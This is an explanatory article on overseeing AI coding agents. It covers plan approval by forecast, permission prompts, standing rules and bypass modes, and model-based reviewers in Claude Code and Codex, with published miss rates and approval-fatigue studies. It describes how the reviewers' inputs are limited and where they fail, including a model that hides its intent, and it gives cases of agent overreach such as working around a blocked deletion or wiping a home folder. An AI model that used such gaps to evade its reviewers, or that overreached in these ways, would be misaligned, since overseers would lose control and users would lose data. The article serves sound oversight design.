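# Human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents: approving plans by their predicted consequences

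## What it means to approve a plan by its predicted consequences

People who let an AI system act on their behalf can approve each action just before it happens, or they can approve a whole plan in advance. One way to approve a plan in advance is by its predicted consequences. Before the work starts, someone reads a forecast of what the plan would do to files, records or money, and decides on that basis whether the system may go ahead. The person then watches the work and can stop it.

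The system is an agent, an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. The word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' wordings. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's wording matters more for supervision. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent that plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person, so whoever sets the task cannot know beforehand which actions will follow.

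A plan is the series of actions an agent proposes before carrying them out, while a permission prompt is a request to run a single action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The approver is whoever decides on the action or plan, and need not be human. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place.

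A forecast is the statement of a plan's expected consequences that the approver reads. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose showing it before anyone commits to a decision. The predictor is the model or program that produces the forecast. Researchers call a predictor a world model if it is a model trained or prompted to predict how an environment will change after an action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives a simple case. Before a web agent clicks *Purchase*, it obtains, without touching the live site, a prediction of the page that would follow, and it revises its plan if that page contains an error or an unintended charge.

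*DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for driving agents in a simulated city, uses a program instead. The program takes up to four candidate plans, copies the city's current state, simulates each plan to the end of the day and returns the predicted lateness, spending and energy margin. The researchers added this tool because their agents often misjudged what a plan would do, but rarely because they lacked information. The copy includes only typical traffic, service forecasts and incidents the agent already knows about, so even a step-by-step simulation can miss later events, such as a road closing at noon.

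A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment, so changes made in it do not reach the real one. Running a plan there lets the approver see its effects on the copy instead of relying on a model's prediction. Engineers also use the word for any restriction on what an agent's tools can access, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* does. Such a restriction limits the damage, but it gives the approver no information about a plan's effects unless the restricted environment contains a realistic copy of the data.

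### Four things a person can review

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years. The database stores invoices in a separate table, where each invoice is linked to its account. A rule in the database determines what happens to those invoices when an account is deleted. Supabase's guide *Cascade Deletes* lists five such rules. Under CASCADE, the database deletes the related rows too. Under RESTRICT, it aborts the deletion, and under SET NULL, it keeps the invoices but removes their link to the account. This company's database uses CASCADE, so deleting the accounts would also delete invoices that the company needs for its books.

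A person reviewing a single action sees a permission prompt containing a query such as `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_used < '2024-12-05'`. The query selects the accounts the company had in mind and doesn't contain the word "invoices". To spot the harm, the reviewer would have to remember the rule or look it up, even though the command looks routine.

A plan shows the reviewer more of the task but in less detail. It might list four steps: count the inactive accounts, save a copy of the accounts table, delete the accounts, and report how many were deleted. The plan doesn't mention the invoices either, because it lists actions and the loss of the invoices is an effect. The backup step is sensible, but it covers the wrong table. The reviewer also can't tell from "delete the accounts" whether the agent mistakenly filtered by signup date instead of the date of last use, an error that would have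 been visible in the query. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes the general trade-off: someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in a command's values, while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Developers nevertheless seem to rely on plans. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the invoice case, the agent could follow its plan exactly and the company would still lose its records.

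Only a forecast of the plan's effects would naturally include the invoices. A reviewer might read in it that the plan deletes the inactive accounts and all their invoices, and that the saved copy does not include those invoices. The reviewer could object to that without understanding databases. But the forecast will include the invoices only if the predictor took the CASCADE rule into account. A predictor that works from the query text alone would forecast only what happens to the accounts, which would leave the reviewer no better informed and possibly more confident.

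The finished result comes too late to prevent anything, and in this example it is also misleading. After a successful deletion, PostgreSQL, a common database system, returns the word DELETE and a count of rows. In *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows* (2011), a thread on the PostgreSQL mailing list, a user deleted one row, the cascade removed five more, and the database reported "DELETE 1". According to the thread, the count excludes rows removed through a cascade. The company's reviewer would therefore see a count that exactly matches the number of inactive accounts and seems to confirm that all went well. The company would discover the loss later, when someone opens the invoices table or an auditor asks for an invoice.

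### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

Engineers and lawyers use three terms to describe a person's role in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human involvement.

The ideas go back to supervisory control, in which a machine works alone for short stretches while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the subject for remote-controlled underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's graded scales of automation to their ten levels. The labels have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012)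 used them to separate three kinds of robots: those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire by themselves under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human at all (out of the loop).

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if nothing would happen without them, and on the loop if the system would carry on regardless and they can only divert it. On a standard scale of automation, the change from in the loop to on the loop falls between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto.

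Approving a plan by its predicted consequences combines two of these positions. The person is in the loop for the plan, since nothing happens until they approve it, and on the loop while the plan runs. Claude Code's Plan Mode combines them too, even without a forecast. Anthropic says the user can review, edit and approve the whole plan before anything happens, and can still intervene at any point during execution. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) treats the two positions as separate levels. The agent contacts an "approver" when it fails or reaches a risky step, while an "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

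Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles for different phases of a task, but they warn that people who take part in a process become familiar with it and may lose the critical distance an overseer needs. Someone who has just approved the deletion, for example, may be less likely than another person to suspect a problem with it.

The person supervising may also have less than a minute to intervene. Human Rights Watch treats weapons as effectively out of the loop when human supervision is limited enough, and quotes the robotic-warfare expert Peter W. Singer on a system that shoots down rockets and gives its operator half a second to override it. A single delete command can finish just as quickly, so what happens to the invoices depends almost entirely on whether the person approves the plan.

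### The chain of conditions

That decision protects the invoices only if the predictor identifies the harm, the forecast shows it, and the person notices it and refuses. If the person approves a plan, execution must match what they approved.

The first link breaks if the predictor misses the CASCADE rule. Risk recall, the share of harmful cases that a predictor flags as harmful, measures this link. The second can break even when the first holds, because a summary may describe the loss only as "related records" or not mention it until the third page. The third link depends on a person who may be tired or in a hurry. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" every time without judgment is in the loop but does not oversee anything.

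If the links are independent, the chance of stopping a harmful plan before it runs is the product of the first three:

P(stopped) = P(foreseen) × P(shown) × P(refused)

Suppose a predictor predicts 80 percent of harms, the forecast displays 90 percent of those, and the reviewer rejects 70 percent of the plans whose harm is displayed. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. The share of harmful plans stopped is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, so about half go ahead, even though none of the three rates looks alarming alone. If a more attentive reviewer rejected 90 percent instead of 70, the share stopped would rise to about 0.65. Even with a perfect display and a perfect reviewer, a fifth of the harmful plans would still go ahead because the predictor missed their harms.

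Independence is a strong assumption, because a person may well miss the same hard-to-see harms that the predictor misses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the harmful plans are blatant and half are subtle. The predictor foresees all of the blatant harms and 60 percent of the subtle ones, and the forecast displays 90 percent of the foreseen harms of either kind. When the forecast shows the harm, the reviewer refuses 90 percent of the blatant plans and 50 percent of the subtle ones. The averages are the same 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 as before. The approver now stops 81 percent of the blatant plans and 27 percent of the subtle ones, or 54 percent overall. The total is slightly higher than before, but the approver misses most of the plans with subtle harms, the kind that the invoices represent.

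Links can also fail for the same reason the plan does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that errors can be correlated when the acting model is the only judge of its own work. An agent that overlooked the CASCADE rule when writing the query could easily overlook it again when writing the forecast.

The product also leaves out false blocks, which occur when a warning stops a harmless plan or action. A predictor that flagged every plan would have perfect risk recall but would be useless, so any test of the arrangement has to count false blocks.

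The link between approval and execution is not part of the product because it concerns plans that the person lets through. *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026) applies a strict rule to this link in an experiment where an agent moves a T-shaped object with a pusher. The agent writes a short series of movements to a file and gets back a preview of where the object is likely to go. When the agent commits, the system executes the last version it previewed, even if the agent has since changed the file, so a changed plan needs a new preview.

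For a live database, freezing the plan is not quite enough. An engineer can change a deletion rule between the forecast and the run, so the same query can have different consequences. Agents also adjust their plans as they run. Suppose the rule turns out to be RESTRICT, so the deletion aborts with an error. An agent trying to get around the error could delete the invoices first and then try the accounts again. That would be overreach, an action beyond what the user asked for, and the approver could not have refused it because it was in neither the plan nor the forecast.

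## How coding agents are supervised in late 2026

Coding agents change real files and live systems, and in late 2026 people still supervise them mostly one action at a time. Before an action runs, a standing rule may allow or forbid it. If no rule applies, a person or a second model decides. Claude Code also lets users approve a plan first, but that approval mainly determines who reviews the actions that follow.

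### Prompts, standing rules and bypass

Products differ in how much an agent can do before someone has to answer a permission prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most edits and shell commands. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks less often because the operating system restricts what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access and can typically work only in the current workspace, the project's folder. It edits files and runs routine commands there without asking. When it needs the internet or a file outside the workspace, it stops. The user can then allow that one action or, according to OpenAI's account of its own use of Codex, every action of that type for the rest of the session.

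OpenAI calls this restriction a sandbox, but "access boundary" is a clearer name, because a file that Codex deletes in the workspace is really gone. Claude Code can put a similar boundary around shell commands. According to Anthropic, commands inside it have no network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts a command needs, and an approval gives only that command access to them.

Many people get tired of answering approval prompts and write standing rules instead. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets Claude Code run a project's tests without asking. The rule `Bash(python:*)` looks about as narrow, but it allows any command that starts with `python`, and a Python program can delete a folder or upload a password file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a shell rule by June 2026,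 and that this share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It gives 5 percent for rules that allow any shell command and another 43 percent for rules covering whole interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex with its protections switched off.

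Rules can also forbid an action or force a prompt, and Claude Code applies prohibitions in every mode. In acceptEdits mode, the agent edits files and runs basic file commands in the working folder, including `rm`, which deletes files, and the user reviews the changes afterwards. In dontAsk mode, meant for unattended jobs, Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt.

Users can also turn the checks off, using bypassPermissions in Claude Code or Full access in Codex. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and that 62 percent of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code prompts users before a few actions, such as the most dangerous deletions, though they can turn that prompt off too.

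In July 2026, several users reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often in Full access mode, with neither the access boundary nor a reviewing model switched on (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model tried to point `HOME`, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

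### Plan mode

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user has three main options at the approval prompt: approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, where a model checks its actions; approve the plan but review each edit by hand; or tell the agent to keep planning.

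Shift+Tab normally switches modes, but while the approval prompt is open it approves the plan, so a user trying to switch modes can approve a plan by accident. Someone who wants to leave plan mode without approving has to press Escape first.

### Review by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both use a model instead of a person to answer prompts. The two models get different information and review different actions.

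In auto mode, Claude Code first checks the user's rules, setting aside broad ones such as `Bash(python:*)` because they would let the riskiest commands skip review. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the working folder. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether the action may run.

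The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking, and the model reasons about an action before deciding only if the filter flags it. In test results Anthropic published in March 2026, the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 percent. However, the second stage also raised the share of overreach that the classifier missed, from 6.6 percent to 17 percent of 52 real cases, or about nine.

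When Claude Code itself requests a review, the classifier gets the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and a file of standing project instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because a web page or file may contain prompt injection, which is text that an attacker planted to redirect a model. When Anthropic tried leaving both in, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. Its engineers think a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

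The long default list of blocked actions includes running freshly downloaded code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Users can lift many of these blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval must be specific. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite the history of a shared branch) does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The classifier also enforces prohibitions that users state in the conversation, such as "don't push". But Claude Code condenses long conversations, and if it drops the message containing a prohibition, the classifier can no longer enforce it.

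After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on.

Under Auto-review, Codex's actions inside its access boundary run without review. When Codex asks to cross that boundary, a second Codex agent decides in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer gets a condensed transcript and the exact request. The transcript typically includes the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. Claude Code withholds both the updates and the tool outputs from its classifier. The Codex reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does.

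OpenAI designed the reviewer to block actions that send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, or weaken security in broad or lasting ways, as well as destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. It approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them. After a denial, Codex has to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user, and its instructions forbid workarounds that lead to the same result. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the turn. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still deny it.

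GitHub Copilot has a third version, called assisted permissions. A model evaluates each request to run a command, open a web address or use a file path. According to GitHub (2026), requests the model classifies as clearly safe go ahead and all others go to the user. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, let the agent try something else before turning to the user.

Of these three products, only Claude Code uses a reviewing model by default. Anthropic began making this the default on August 14, 2026, for individual and Team plans. In current versions, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. OpenAI recommends that Codex users start with ordinary approval requests for most tasks. Desktop app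 users have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide. Copilot users also have to select assisted permissions, which became generally available on October 26.

### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. It suspects that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because most prompts concern harmless commands that users should usually approve. Auto-review uses a model, which doesn't get tired, and it still approves 99.1 percent of the requests it gets.

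People's own accounts are better evidence of approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

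About 77 percent of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, paying little attention to routine prompts might do little harm, because they would still check the dangerous ones carefully. Anthropic tested a similar idea.

### One dangerous command in each session

For the study, published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode.

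The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
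| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier would have stopped 937 commands and the person 6 more, for a total of 943. Adding the person would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by about 0.6 percentage points, and 110 commands would have passed both.

The reviewers refused 13.6 percent of the commands overall. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught only 6. That is 5 percent, compared with 14.6 percent of the commands the classifier blocked. Six is a small count, but chance would rarely produce a gap this wide. It seems that some commands were hard for both the reviewers and the classifier, so multiplying their miss rates would have overstated the protection from using both.

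Testers in the study also showed fatigue. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. A person working behind a classifier would see far fewer prompts and might tire less. But even at the 17 percent rate, that person would have caught only about 20 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed.

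Several limitations make 13.6 percent unreliable as a general measure of human attention. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing of their own at risk and may not have known which commands were normal for the project. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could, however, have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report false blocks by either side in this study.

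The commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes the human result more worrying. But the results don't show how well either reviewer would catch a harm that isn't visible in the command, such as the loss of the invoices.

The comparison is also with a typical reviewer rather than a careful one. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

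Anthropic's other tests had similar results but were narrower. It had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database, which the user hadn't explicitly asked for, in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Because the sample was drawn from flagged sessions, neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

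Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting deliberate attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. Another company, Trajectory Labs, attempted 720 prompt injections against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference comes from the models rather than their reviewers. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review thus cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two thirds, and OpenAI has since released a newer version.

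### How little reaches a person

A reviewing model changes the user's job because it leaves the user so few decisions. Trębacz and colleagues give a count, which they label illustrative, from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the access boundary and ran without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual approval mode. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

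The user thus answers 3 requests instead of 720. OpenAI similarly estimates that, in general, agents stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. These figures measure interruptions, not how many of the 713 approved actions or the 9,280 unreviewed ones were harmful. An agent can ruin an afternoon's unsaved work inside the workspace without triggering Auto-review.

The researchers tested safety on synthetic cases because real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of the overreach cases. It denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2 percent when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. According to the researchers, most of the additional misses weren't serious. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that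 strategically hides its intentions, because it can write a request that looks innocent or do its damage inside the boundary.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts are a security risk because frustrated users switch to Full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's figures on standing rules and bypass mode support this argument. Without a reviewing model, many users would probably review very little, so a model that misses one case of overreach in ten is a clear improvement for them.

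### Plans and diffs get more attention

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions. Users reject a plan by choosing "keep planning", which is also the ordinary way to ask for changes, such as adding missing tests or replacing a library the team dislikes. Anthropic counted rejections without separating harmful plans from harmless ones, so the difference doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

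Suppose, with invented numbers, that one plan in a hundred is dangerous. Users could reject 39 percent of plans whether they caught every dangerous one or missed them all, because dangerous plans would account for at most one in 39 rejections. The rejection rate does suggest that users read plans and have opinions about them, which can't be inferred from a 97 percent approval rate.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they intervene while an agent is working. The most common reason, at 65 percent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Another 54 percent named a wrong or overcomplicated approach, while 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. These answers concern running agents and not plans, but they fit the idea that developers mostly correct direction. (The shares overlap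 because respondents could give several reasons.)

The survey also shows that developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 64, or 61 percent, often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't, 70 percent against 43. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

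Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed in a file, were an exception. They less often approved four risky types of action without examining them: reading secrets, accessing personal or confidential data, changing deployment or production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. That is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because cautious people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to examine actions before approving them. Also, only six of the 76 links the researchers tested between review habits and approvals were statistically significant.

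All of this is self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without a close look can be sensible. The researchers treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. They hypothesize, for future studies to test, that prompts previewing an action's effects would lead to closer review and better decisions, not only more confidence. A diff would be a poor substitute for such a preview because it shows changes to files but not rows deleted from a database.

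### Judging the command or judging its effects

Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action's real-world impact and not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does. The classifier judges this from the commands and the conversation around them, and Claude Code looks up the state of the environment for it in only a few cases. Claude Code checks for unsaved changes to the code before a command that could discard them, and it checks whether the destination is public before a push.

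Under one of the blocking rules, the classifier blocks a forced deletion such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if nothing in the conversation it receives shows which folder the variable refers to. The agent can clear the block by writing out the full path. That identifies the folder, but the classifier may still have no information about what is in it.

In most of the missed cases of overreach that Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier had recognized the danger, such as a force-push, but had wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This analysis may understate how hard it is to foresee harm. Anthropic assembled the 52 cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they could not have included a harm that nobody noticed.

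The lost invoices could easily go unnoticed that way, because the command matches the user's request to delete the inactive accounts. Even if the agent had looked up the database's deletion rules beforehand, Claude Code would strip the result from its review request, so the classifier would never receive the word CASCADE. Codex's reviewer might find the rule in its transcript or look it up, although it seldom runs such checks. Either model might still block the command because it deletes production data, but the user, who wants the accounts gone, would then probably approve it. Neither review includes a trial run on a copy of the database, where someone could see that the invoices had disappeared.

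## Deciding which choices to leave to the agent

Someone who approves a whole plan gives up part of the control that permission prompts offer. The agent picks the tools and the order of the steps, and it can recover from small failures, such as a download that times out, without asking. The person still decides which outcomes are acceptable, which trade-offs to make and whether to allow irreversible effects. In the account-deletion example, the agent can choose to delete the accounts all at once or in batches of a thousand, but the company decides whether it can do without its invoices.

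*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions. It proposes giving agents an "envelope" of actions they may take alone. More severe actions require the system to have higher confidence that they fall inside the envelope. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) leaves people with three functions: deciding what the system ought to do, answering for what it does, and being able to stop it. None of these requires a person to approve individual actions.

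The agent or a separate predictor, rather than the person, works out what a command will do and chooses which effects to report. A plan that touches forty files and three database tables has hundreds of effects, most of them trivial, so the forecast has to leave most of them out. Whatever writes the forecast therefore has a good deal of influence over whether the person approves the plan.

Economists call a related difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which whoever receives a task may have different aims from the person who delegated it, and may withhold information. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply it to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They think most present agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that badly specified training objectives can still lead them away from what people intended. An agent can also leave something out of a forecast without any motive for doing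 so, as with the invoices.

### He and Lim's proposal

He and Lim argue that approving single steps gives people control without foresight. The consequences of a step often depend on later steps, so the user has to imagine what will follow, which is hard and often inaccurate. Early choices can also close off later ones. The agent can search many paths, but the user sees only the one it proposes, so a risky proposal may look fine to someone who doesn't know there was an alternative.

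One proposal is "simulation-in-the-loop", in which the agent shows the user several possible futures, with notes on the risks, opportunities, trade-offs and uncertainties of each, before anyone commits to one. The purpose is to let the user explore, and perhaps discover a preference they hadn't mentioned, rather than to compute the best plan.

Their example is a trip through several cities. The agent prefers Path A, which has a one-hour layover and costs less than the alternatives. A user who sees only that proposal might well approve it. The simulation shows that Path A has a 30 percent risk of delay because the connection is short. Path B, a later flight with a longer layover, removes that risk for another $50. Path D goes to a different airport, which the user hadn't considered.

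The choice depends on how much a delay would cost the user as well as how likely it is. If Path B really removes the 30 percent risk, the extra $50 pays off on average when a delay would cost more than about $167 (50 ÷ 0.3). Someone on the way to a wedding will probably pay it, while someone with a free afternoon may not, so the agent can't make that trade-off without knowing what the trip is for. The user also needs an accurate forecast, because if the true risk were 5 percent, the threshold would be $1,000.

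Anyone building such a system has three design choices to make, according to He and Lim:

- **How far ahead to look.** A longer forecast can include later harm, but its errors accumulate. A forecast that ends when the accounts are gone would miss the bookkeeper's trouble at the end of the month.
- **How many alternatives to show.** A single path encourages tunnel vision, while many can overwhelm the user. The paths also have to differ in ways that matter. Deleting accounts in batches of 500 or 1,000 is hardly a choice, but archiving them instead of deleting them is.
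- **How much detail to give.** Running the code gives rich information but takes time. A language model can sketch the outcome faster, but it may omit something critical or make something up.

He and Lim concede that reliable simulation is feasible in well-defined settings such as games and code execution, but much harder elsewhere. Language models asked to predict their own futures may overlook dependencies or be too optimistic. Someone also has to decide which futures are worth showing the user, and comparing them takes effort. If users can't make sense of the simulated outcomes, the simulation only gives them more information they can't use.

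He and Lim's paper is a proposal with no experiment, so it does not test whether people who see several futures make better decisions. The 30 percent figure is part of an illustration. Their case is strongest for actions that can't be undone. It seems weaker for much everyday coding, where trying a change and undoing it can be easier than forecasting its effects.

### An attention budget

With permission prompts, developers must make "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions a day, according to Anthropic. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each would spend about 33 minutes on them. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess because Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each.

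If the same 200 actions come in five plans and the developer spends 6 minutes on each plan, the total is 30 minutes, about the same as before. The developer spends 36 times as long on each plan as on a prompt, but each plan covers 40 actions, so the time per action falls slightly, from 10 seconds to 9.

Any benefit therefore has to come from what the developer reads in those six minutes. The developer would gain little from reading forty commands in a row but could gain a lot from reading a short list of their lasting effects. Most of the commands probably have none, so the developer can spend the time on the few that do.

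The drawback is that one wrong approval now lets about 40 actions through. If the agent is working on the wrong database, 40 prompts give the developer 40 chances to notice. With an invented 5 percent chance of noticing at each prompt, independent of the others, the developer would catch the mistake 87 percent of the time, on average around the fourteenth prompt. Thirteen actions would already have run by then. A plan review would have to catch the mistake 87 percent of the time to match that detection rate, but it would catch it before any damage. The independence assumption overstates how often the prompts would work, since someone who has overlooked the database's name ten times will probably overlook it again.

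In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a reviewer with limited attention. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed number of reviews, called the capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20 percent. In a run with 125 mostly difficult actions and a capacity of 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, and 42 percent got through when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64 percent. This result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. It supports asking for review less often, but it doesn't show that people would spend the full six minutes on a fifth plan. Claude Code users reject plans more often than single actions (39 percent against 3 percent), but that doesn't show it either.

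### Rules written in advance

Supervisors can also save attention by deciding beforehand which kinds of consequences an agent may cause. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who had no professional software background. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

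Each participant used one of three permission designs. In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action. In the second, 44 people reviewed only 10 actions, including all the overreach, because a model had already allowed the other 8. The remaining 35 people set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions.

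After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the design with model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rule-writers answered fewer prompts, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but their total time was not reliably shorter once Yan included the time they spent writing rules.

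People usually put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked only overreach in the simulated day. They couldn't have known that in advance, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, but it made their protection depend on their later answers. People approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran under this design, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

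| Overreach action | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved after model review | Approved under an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
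| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
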